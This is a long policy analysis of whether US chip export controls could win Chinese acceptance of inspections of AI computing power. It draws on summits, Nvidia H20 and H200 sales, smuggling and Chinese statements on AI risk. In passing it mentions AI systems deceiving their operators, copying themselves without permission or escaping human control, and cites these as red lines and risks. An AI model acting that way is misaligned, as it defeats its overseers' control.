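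Huawei's dealings with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, show why a list of chips could be dangerous to the country that provides it. Huawei used two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to obtain the processor parts of its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in breach of American controls, and Washington discovered this late. Rhodium Group says the scheme made it much harder to estimate how many chips China could produce by itself. American government sources put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips, while other estimates that included parts from TSMC reached 700,000 or more.

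An honest inventory would have narrowed that range, and physically examining the chips might have revealed where their parts came from. A treaty verifier would want this information to be sure of the count, and BIS would want it to decide which company to restrict next. Inspectors in a factory could also learn which foreign machines SMIC depends on and who maintains them. Rhodium reported that Washington was trying to make Japan and the Netherlands adopt US limits on such maintenance.

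Rhodium also warned that major Chinese advances could still lead to "a reflexive tightening of controls". If Washington holds China to a fixed level of performance, evidence of progress invites new restrictions. But if Washington lets Nvidia sell any chip comparable to China's best, that evidence could bring China better American chips, giving Beijing a reason to show what Huawei can do. Rhodium expected the controls on chipmaking tools to remain even then.

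China should therefore fear disclosure most at chip factories and less at data centres full of legally imported chips, which BIS already knows about. It should also fear disclosure less if a treaty body could keep its findings from the officials who write export controls. If China rejected inspections even with a credible barrier, it would probably have some other reason.

### Is trust scarcer than leverage?

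One critic has replied directly to the export control specialist who called leverage a precondition for a pause. The critic accepts that chip controls could be a sensible bargaining tool if Washington wanted a mutual pause, but argues that a deal also needs trust, which is scarce on both sides. In the critic's view, the United States' global power would give it plenty of leverage over China without the controls, so adding leverage at the expense of trust makes a deal less likely.

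The critic ranks the options by their effect on trust. Never taking a damaging step is best, withdrawing it is second best, and continuing it is worst. By analogy, asset prices fell sharply when Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs in 2025 and partly recovered when he partly reversed them, although investors had just learned how unpredictable he was. In another example, the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, even though the two countries' armies had fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s.

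The ranking is plausible, but it doesn't show how much trust a withdrawal restores or how quickly. The recovery after Korea took almost half a century. Accepting inspections would also be harder to undo than buying after the tariff reversal, because investors could sell again within minutes and China could not take back what inspectors had learned. The US decision to let H20 sales to China resume in July 2025 is a more direct test, and it seems to have restored little trust. Beijing questioned the chip's security that month and then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

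General global power is also a poor substitute for a specific concession to trade. Washington can release chips in stages as China admits inspectors, which it cannot do with its alliances or the dollar. Still, the critic can accept that chip controls add leverage and be right if the loss of trust outweighs it, though so far nobody has measured either.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report, gives the critic some support. Xiao argues that treating technology too much as a security matter deepens mistrust and makes safety cooperation politically difficult just when it is most needed. Sun says that difficulties with verification and a lack of strategic trust complicate arms control talks. But both want cooperation to continue in less sensitive areas while the rivalry goes on.

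### China's pursuit of self-reliance before 2022

Supporters of the leverage view reply that China was trying to replace American chips long before the October 2022 controls. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry, with about 139 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion) in its first phase and about 204 billion yuan in a second phase that began in 2019. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and key materials by 2025. They conclude that the controls did not create China's ambition for independence and that lifting them would not end it.

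The fund's later growth does not show how much the 2022 controls added to spending. Its third phase, in 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan, about 70% more than the second. But the second had already been almost 50% larger than the first, so spending was rising quickly before the controls. That earlier growth also came amid American pressure. In 2018 the US government temporarily cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that depended on American parts, and in 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, so suppliers needed licences to sell Huawei American technology.

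The reply rebuts the claim that denial caused China's self-reliance policy, but it is weaker against Rhodium Group's claim that the 2022 controls accelerated that policy. Before the controls, the government wanted Chinese chips while many Chinese companies preferred to buy American ones, and Rhodium thinks a strategy of keeping China dependent was arguably still viable. The controls brought the companies' interests closer to the government's. The reply also doesn't address the suspicion of American motives or the fear of disclosure, since neither depends on when China began investing in chips.

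The leverage view also has a problem if China was always going to replace American chips. Access to them would then have lost value with or without controls, and the United States would have wasted some of that value by denying access for years without offering to trade it.

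## The view that secrecy and fear of AI matter more than chips

On this view, China will accept verification of its AI computing power if its leaders come to fear uncontrolled AI and if the checks bind the United States equally. Otherwise it will refuse. How many chips the United States lets it buy makes little difference.

In the inequality *D + pA − I > R*, fear of AI lowers the value of racing without a deal (*R*) more than it lowers the value of a deal that limits both sides (*D*). Suppose Beijing thinks an AI catastrophe would do China harm equal to *L*, and puts its probability at *q* without a deal and *q′* with one. Including this risk raises the value of a deal relative to racing by (*q* − *q′*)*L*. If American chips are worth 10 to China and the harm from a catastrophe is 1,000, a deal that cuts the risk from 5% to 3% is worth an extra 20, twice as much as the chips.

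The same arithmetic gives China a safety reason to insist on reciprocal inspections. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a catastrophe could easily start there. If inspectors visited only Chinese data centres, *q′* would be almost as high as *q*, and even a Chinese government that feared AI would gain little from accepting them.

Secrecy affects *I*, the harm from being inspected. A state that hides its military computing has something to lose from inspections whether or not its companies can buy H200s, and inspectors may learn more than they were sent to check. Supporters of the distrust view think chip controls increase this harm, while supporters of the other-causes view think it was already high.

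The Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent because it accepted American inspectors while Western governments were restricting exports of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. In 1988, under a treaty that abolished intermediate-range nuclear missiles, it let the inspectors set up a permanent post outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. This fits Dong's point that the two sides in the Cold War agreed to arms control before they trusted each other. But the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for missiles, and what they saw was of little use to the officials who controlled computer exports. In China's case, Washington would be counting the same chips it is trying to deny the country.

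### The talks and the chip rules, side by side

If secrecy and fear of AI matter more than chips, official AI talks between the United States and China should depend on how worried the two governments are and on what each asks of the other. Changes in chip policy should have little effect on the talks.

| AI talks | Chip policy around that time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside summit, November 2023 | BIS had tightened the limits a month earlier | A promise to hold talks on AI |
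| Geneva, May 2024 | The tighter limits were in force | An exchange of views |
| Lima summit, November 2024 | BIS tightened the controls again about two weeks later | A pledge of human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | BIS had opened the way to H200 sales in January | A promise to hold a new AI dialogue |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | H200 sales were still legal, but few chips had arrived | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
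| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | BIS had restricted remote access three days earlier | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions |

China did raise American restrictions in Geneva. Beijing's published account of the meeting included a protest against American efforts to restrict and suppress Chinese AI, though it did not mention chips. The White House said its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI. The two governments held no second round of talks before President Biden left office.

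At the Beijing summit two years later, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, played down chip controls as a topic. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, goes further and reports that the controls did not come up at all. The leaders discussed shared safety standards and signed nothing. This could support the view that secrecy and fear matter more than chips, but it could also mean that Beijing did not want the chips on offer. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips. A government that is turning chips away has little reason to complain about access to them, although it could still complain about access to chipmaking tools.

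The September agreement came out of the trade talks. A few days before the summit, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent wanted the two sides to develop protocols for the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state groups. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

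Diplomats and security officials held the earlier talks in Geneva. The trade channel instead brings AI risk to the officials who negotiate tariffs, which might make it easier to exchange chips for inspections but also makes it easier for a trade dispute to stop the AI talks.

The agreement contains little. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents but, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, did not define an incident. The two governments also use different terms for the dialogue. The White House said both leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", while China's Foreign Ministry kept calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

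### What the two sides planned for November

The dialogue's next exchange was due in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. Reuters reported the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), published by The Straits Times.

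The most detailed Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue") cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. It sets out three areas for progress:

- a shared definition of "major risk" and of serious loss of control
- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones, how quickly and with what information
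- a wider discussion in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

Neither agenda included inspections or any count of chips. The closest item was Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion that a side that fails to report an incident should face consequences. To enforce that, Washington would need some way to detect an escaped Chinese model that Beijing had not reported, and Beijing would need the same for American models. Verification might therefore enter the talks through the incident channel. It would probably begin with activity logs and tests of models rather than an inventory of data centres.

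It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. By 17 November, a day before the Shenzhen gathering opened, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. A week later, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), called the agreement to talk a good first step and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The article's photo caption still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have treated the summit itself as the next round, since Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue.

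At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the two governments again gave different accounts. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. Xinhua reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but its account does not mention military decisions, chips or inspections. Neither side has explained how the military pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). After Lima in 2024, both governments published the pledge on nuclear weapons. The new pledge covers far more, but only one side has announced it, which makes it a poor basis for asking to check compliance.

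### What the comparison can show

The American and Chinese governments kept talking about AI both after Washington eased the chip controls and after it tightened them. Xinhua reported that He Lifeng protested to Bessent and Greer on 6 November about recent American economic restrictions, but agreed in the same call to keep the consultations going. BIS issued the remote-access rule ten days later, and Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI risk.

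The steps in the table are good evidence that chip controls do not stop conversations, but they are almost no evidence about inspections. None of them involved an inspection, so a government that would never admit an inspector could agree to them all.

Supporters of the distrust view could also cite the lack of formal AI dialogue between the two governments from their meeting in Lima in November 2024 to their meeting in Beijing in May 2026. During those eighteen months, the United States introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, issued the AI Diffusion Rule and halted H20 sales. But the period also included a change of American president and a severe tariff war, either of which could explain the lack of dialogue.

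Trade could also explain why the talks resumed. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders extended a trade truce by two months at the September summit, while Washington was still pressing for normal supplies of Chinese rare earths. Both governments had reasons to keep relations calm that had little to do with AI. Washington has since restricted chips further. By 24 November it had put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba, on an export blacklist, Caixin reported. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which will give another indication of how much pressure the talks can withstand.

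### How worried Beijing is

Official Chinese warnings about AI have become hard to dismiss as diplomatic politeness. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace. The essay warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay appeared on the same day as the remote-access rule, so it was not a response to the rule.

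The essay does not call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous, since some readers understand it more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

China's AI safety framework also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic researchers warned in September that AI could escape human control. At the White House that month, Xi also called for human control of AI and said that China and the United States should not be guarding against each other, according to Xinhua.

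Chinese AI companies sound much less worried. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to take human-level AI seriously now, but not AI far beyond it. If their leaders influence the government, the *Qiushi* essay may overstate how worried Beijing is.

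Beijing also dismissed the AI industry's own slowdown proposal as fearmongering, according to Stan. This is only weak evidence that Beijing has little fear of AI, because the proposal came from Amodei's September essay, which also called for denying China chips. Beijing may have been rejecting the danger, Amodei himself or the chip policy, and we can't tell which from its response. A slowdown proposal that did not also ask China to accept the chip controls would be a better test.

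Fear of AI alone would not be enough to make China accept verification. If China worries only about its own companies' models, it can send its own regulators to inspect them. It needs foreign verification only if it also worries about American models and can inspect those in return. Fear could also make China less willing to accept a deal. If its leaders think that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, they may prefer to have it first.

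### Chinese scientists on limits that others can check

Some Chinese scientists have supported verification in AI safety. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western scientists in Venice at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their joint statement called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by AI developers and potentially by other states. A statement from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which Yao also signed, called for specific and verifiable red lines that AI systems must not cross.

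These are the clearest Chinese endorsements of verification, and the Venice statement raises the possibility of states checking each other. But red lines concern what AI systems do, such as deceiving their operators or copying themselves without permission. An inspector could check much of that by testing models, and would need to count chips only if the agreement also limited the size of training runs. The scientists were also speaking for themselves, and they gave up far less by signing a statement with foreign colleagues than the state would by opening a Huawei supplier to inspectors.

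Their views could still matter. Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that not all Chinese policy comes directly from Xi, drawing on Sheehan's argument that leading intellectuals help to inspire and frame it. Party media have also published such people's views. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a *People's Daily* commentator that humans probably could not understand much of what a superintelligence thought and did, which would make it harder to control. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published extracts in February, nine months before the *Qiushi* essay.

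### Whether the United States would accept the same checks

The other half of the view concerns reciprocity, which Washington currently resists more clearly than Beijing. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for safeguards at the same summit. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A body with the right to inspect American data centres would probably count as such a scheme.

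Trump sounded more open after Shenzhen, saying he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". But nothing in the published record of the talks suggests that Washington has offered to let anyone count American chips. China has therefore not had to say whether it would accept mutual checks. It can call for safeguards at little risk while the United States is unlikely to agree to them.

Xi describes the new relationship as resting on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Identical inspections would formally satisfy those terms, but a deal that froze both countries' stocks of chips would still fix an American advantage of about seven to one. Beijing could reasonably object that the limits were unfair even if the inspections were fair. To meet that objection, Washington would have to reduce its own stock or let China catch up to some agreed level, which would probably mean easing the chip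 controls. The view that other causes matter more than chips is therefore least convincing where it separates reciprocity from chip policy.

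## What access to American chips is worth to China

Chip denial gives Washington something to trade only if Beijing wants American chips enough to accept inspections for them. A small change to the earlier inequality shows how much depends on this. Suppose Washington offers a package that combines chip access, limits on AI work in both countries and inspections to verify those limits. China accepts if

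*pA + R > E + S*

*A* is still the value to China of the access it would gain, and *p* is still the probability that China gets and keeps that access. *R* now means the value to China of verified limits on the United States, minus what China loses by limiting itself. *E* is the harm China expects from what inspectors learn, and *S* is the political damage from letting them in. Together, *E* and *S* replace the earlier *I*.

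The numbers in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Package | *pA* | *R* | *E + S* | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial, so no access to gain | 0 | 2 | 3 | Refuse (2 against 3) |
| Early denial, few Chinese substitutes | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 2 | 5 | Accept (7 against 5) |
| Later denial, better Chinese substitutes | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 2 | 7 | Refuse (3.2 against 7) |
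| Later denial, checks on imported chips only | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0 | 2 | Refuse (1.2 against 2) |

Between the first two rows, denial raises the drawbacks of inspections from 3 to 5, but it also raises the value of the access on offer from 0 to 5, so China switches from refusing to accepting, as the leverage view predicts. By the third row, Chinese chips have reduced *A*, while suspicion has reduced *p* and raised *E + S*, as the distrust view predicts. China would refuse this package even if it were certain that the United States would keep its promise (*p* = 1), because the benefits would total 6 and the drawbacks 7.

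The package in the last row places little burden on China, but it puts no limits on the United States, so the chips are China's only reason to accept inspections. They are reason enough once *p* passes 0.5. On the other-causes view, none of these values of *A* matters much. If *R* were 10, China would accept all three of the wider packages, including the one without denial.

*A* includes only what a deal would add to what China can already get. Washington already allows H200 sales without wider inspections, so promising H200s again would add little. Chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad reduce *A* in the same way.

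### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese companies bought the H20 eagerly while both governments allowed the sales. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts Nvidia's 2024 H20 sales in China at hundreds of thousands of chips, worth $12 billion to $15 billion. Demand rose again in early 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's new models. Washington halted sales in April, which led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion. Once sales were legal again, Beijing discouraged them, and according to Brookings, Nvidia sold none and stopped making the chip.

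Chinese companies had been competing to buy the H20 only months before President Trump called it "obsolete" that August. Its performance cannot have fallen enough in that time to explain the change. The more important difference was that Washington had shown it could cut off the supply at will.

The H200 was a much better offer than the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful. The January licence terms capped volumes, mandated tests in an American laboratory and required sellers to screen out military users. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Chinese buyers had to submit to inspections as a condition of purchase, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). He did not say whether any inspection had taken place.

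The Institute for Security and Technology reports that some researchers estimate these terms would allow China to buy just under a million H200s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so a million of them would increase China's stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents by about half.

Very few of these chips have reached mainland China. Washington approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each can buy up to 75,000 chips according to Stan, or 100,000 according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By mid-May none of the buyers had received any. In July Kessler said there had been "very few shipments", although BIS had approved about $10 billion of H200 licences, according to the congressional news service Legis1.

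The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, Deccan Chronicle reported, and regulators said the companies could ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. But Hong Kong cannot supply enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

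American licensing does not seem to have been the main obstacle. BIS refused some orders, but Kessler also pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### How few is few?

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. Nvidia's accounts suggest he was only partly right. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of about $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, which is substantial but small compared with what the licences allowed.

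Chinese companies probably wanted many more H200s. Reuters reported that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, but Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale. If this is right, orders were low mainly because the Chinese government was keeping the chips out.

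But the Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the others. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, over seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter and well above what had been licensed by July. Washington may have approved more licences since, and some of the chips may have come through middlemen. The two people who gave Reuters the figure may also have overestimated the number. But even 200,000 chips would be more than twice as many as Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter imply.

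Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why. Low sales after mid-November are therefore not evidence of Chinese reluctance to buy.

### What Chinese companies will pay

Prices on the unofficial market are the clearest sign that Chinese companies still want American chips. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $115,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for sale to China.

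Using these prices to value a deal would overstate *A*. Unofficial sellers charge extra for the risk of getting caught, and the prices are offers rather than confirmed sales. Prices would also fall if a million chips entered the country. Beijing has helped push them up by holding back legal imports. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is well below the price per chip in the server offers, so prices seem to vary a lot.

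Chinese companies have also placed very large orders for weaker Nvidia products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card complies with American export limits, so it presumably comes without the H200's licence terms. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may be able to fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia could fill at about 1%.

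Buyers often order more than they need when they expect to receive only a fraction, so $35 billion is probably higher than actual demand. Still, the three companies were prepared to rely on Nvidia for much of their computing power. One reason may be that they compete with Huawei in cloud services and AI, and Brookings suggests they would prefer not to depend on a competitor for chips.

### Smuggling and renting abroad

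Smuggling shows that some Chinese buyers will break American law to get these chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, several times the computing power of the H200s Nvidia appears to have sold China legally. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026). He denied that the company had knowingly diverted technology.

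Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that allegedly diverted chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, reports that the company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no experience of running data centres. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and used the money to buy billions of dollars of AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company. At the price assumed above, each billion dollars would buy about 33,000 H200s, three times as many as any one Chinese company is reported to have received on the mainland. The hearing did not establish how many of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China.

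Renting is harder to measure. Brookings judges the reported use of foreign data centres to be marginal and thinks Chinese chips now meet the country's commercial and military needs. The Institute for Security and Technology, by contrast, calls the cloud a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the best chips. Megaspeed's purchases make it hard to believe that foreign computing power was marginal for Alibaba, at least. Neither organisation gives a total for renting across China.

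Smuggling and renting show that American chips are worth a lot to the companies that use them, but they also make an official offer of access worth less, because companies can get chips without accepting inspectors. A company that already has a data centre full of Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less to gain from a deal. The November 2026 rule on remote access should make an offer more attractive because it blocks much of the renting, though some companies may smuggle more instead. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in February that tighter cloud rules could push demand back towards hardware and unofficial markets.

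This also measures what the companies want, but only the Chinese government can admit inspectors to the country's data centres and factories. Alibaba would gain from more Nvidia chips, but Beijing also has to consider how those chips would affect Huawei.

### What China can make for itself

Chinese factories produce far fewer advanced AI chips than China could use. The January terms might allow China to import a million H200s. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, that is more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected Chinese factories to make in 2026, which implies an output of fewer than 500,000. The forecast dates from the start of the year, and estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of more than three.

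Output is even harder to forecast because American controls also cover high-bandwidth memory. Huawei and its manufacturer could have enough processors but too little memory to finish all the chips.

Chinese chips are catching up, but the H200 remains better. In November 2026 AsiaOne wrote that Chinese chips could not yet match some of its capabilities, especially for training models with Nvidia's software. The Institute for Security and Technology also says the H200 is better for connecting large numbers of chips and does more work per unit of electricity. Tuning models carefully to Chinese hardware narrows the gap. DeepSeek, for example, optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips.

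Huawei hopes to narrow the gap further by stacking layers of circuits instead of shrinking them. According to Brookings, Huawei claims that this approach, called LogicFolding, would match the performance of a 1.4-nanometre chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by 2031. Even if Huawei meets that target, American chips would still be useful to China for several years.

China's own chips made up 41% of shipments in 2025, but they probably meet a smaller share of its need. Their share of shipments would probably have been lower if American controls had not limited imports, and the unfilled orders for RTX cards suggest that Chinese companies would buy much more computing power if anyone could supply it.

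Brookings argues that China needs American chips less than it appears from Washington. Like Chatham House, it thinks cheaper models may be good enough for spreading AI through the economy, which is the aim of Beijing's AI Plus policy. This seems reasonable for many business uses, but less convincing for a government that worries about losing a race to build much more powerful AI. Running cheap models for hundreds of millions of people also takes a lot of chips.

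### What Beijing was refusing

The poor quality of the chips on offer does not explain Beijing's refusals well. China turned away the H20, then restricted the H200, which is six times as powerful, even though neither its own factories nor smuggling could meet demand. Quality does seem to affect which exceptions it makes. According to a July report by The Information, summarised by AsiaOne, officials told companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to prioritise Chinese chips for inference. Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training, so Beijing was allowing American chips for the work where it found them hardest to replace.

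Researchers at Fudan University blame Washington's conditions, and that is a better explanation. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that closer checks on customers also raise fears of espionage and give a country more reason to rely on its own computing power. It warns that each added condition can shorten the time American companies keep their influence in China.

But Beijing let in tens of thousands of H200s after Washington announced those conditions. If it objected to them on principle, it should have refused every chip. It may have tolerated the conditions for a small number of chips it badly needed, but not for a million. It had also turned away the H20 months before the January terms existed.

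Beijing's restrictions are most consistent with a fear of dependence on American chips. Early in 2026, it was reportedly making some import approvals conditional on companies buying Chinese chips in a 70:30 ratio. By July it was considering approving fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and in August it wanted most licensed chips to stay outside the mainland. These measures all limit how much Chinese AI runs on American hardware at home, but none would make the American tests, revenue-sharing or inspections less intrusive.

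Brookings gives two reasons for this fear. One is that Washington approved the H20, banned it and approved it again, so Beijing expects the H200 to go the same way. This lowers *p*, the chance of keeping access, and a more credible promise might help. The other is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to design and make the country's chips, and will accept weaker AI models for some years to achieve that. A credible promise would not help with this, because a more reliable supply of American chips would give Chinese companies less reason to buy from Huawei.

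Brookings compares this with Beijing's treatment of American payment cards. Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market in the early 2000s, although they had better networks than China UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard got a licence only in 2020 and processed its first domestic transaction in 2024. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. Visa was still waiting for a licence in 2026.

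The UnionPay comparison shows how long Beijing is willing to put up with a worse product. It is less useful for predicting when China will catch up in chips, because no foreign government was trying to deny UnionPay the equipment it needed. A ten-year delay also matters less in card payments than it might in AI.

Beijing has been rationing American chips, and it can allow more when Chinese companies are short of them and fewer when Huawei has chips to sell. Brookings overstated the loss when it concluded in June that the United States had permanently lost the Chinese market, with a share of zero, because Nvidia later made $2.4 billion in sales there.

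Huang also argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But Beijing now restricts imports too, so Huawei would keep much of that protection even if the United States lifted its controls.

Rationing means that *A* varies with the number of chips. The first 10,000 H200s a company receives can train its most important models, and they hardly affect Huawei's sales. The next 65,000 are more likely to replace Huawei chips, so the company still wants them but the government does not. This could explain why Beijing accepted some chips under terms that it would refuse according to the last row of the table. The value of a small number of chips to China apparently outweighed the drawbacks of the terms.

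The buyers agreed to inspections in exchange for chips, if Kessler described the terms accurately. But a company's promise to its supplier does not commit the Commerce Ministry, which must still agree to any visit. Beijing may have let the chips in because it expected few visits or none, so its decision does not show that China has accepted inspections.

### Would a better chip change the answer?

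Blackwell chips are the obvious next offer. The much higher price of Blackwell servers on the unofficial market suggests that Chinese companies would want them badly. They also outperform Huawei's chips by more than the H200 does, so Beijing would probably let in more of them for training. But it would also have more reason to fear dependence, because developers who built their models around Blackwell would find it even harder to go back to Huawei.

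China may also be refusing the H200 to get something better, as Doshi thinks it did with the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that Beijing could use H200 imports as leverage in wider bargaining. If so, its refusals make American chips look less valuable to it than they are. An offer of Blackwell chips would help to show whether Beijing is bargaining or fears dependence. It should accept them in large numbers if it is bargaining, but would ration them too if it fears dependence.

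Washington is unlikely to run that test soon. McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026. The act would write the ban on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months.

Chipmaking tools might be worth more to Beijing than any chip, because they would help Huawei instead of competing with it. They would let China meet its need for computing power without giving up its goal of self-reliance, although it would still depend on foreign companies for parts and maintenance. An offer of tools could therefore raise *A* much more than an offer of H200s.

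American politics is moving in the opposite direction. McGuire also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of immersion lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. China still relies on these machines to print the fine patterns on advanced chips. A concession on tools would also weaken the leverage that chip denial is supposed to give Washington, because the tools would help China do without American chips.

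## What China has agreed to in return for American technology

China's dealings with the United States are the most direct evidence on whether it would accept inspections in return for access to technology. Over about forty years, China has refused American checks on imported goods, allowed them on its own terms and, in 2022, let them resume under threat. It also promised three times to limit its missile exports in return for relief from American sanctions.

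| Episode | What Washington withheld or threatened | What China conceded | How well it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast computers, 1998 | Very little, because sales continued | Checks at China's discretion | One completed check in the first months, a few dozen a year later |
| End-use understanding, 2004 | Easier licensing | More visits, under agreed procedures | Smooth at first, but China allowed no visits for over two years before October 2022 |
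| Trusted buyers, 2009 | Suspension of licence-free imports | Audits of records and interviews with staff | The programme survived |
| Missile exports, 1992 to 2000 | Satellites, launches and other technology | Promises, but no inspections | Repeated disputes over breaches |
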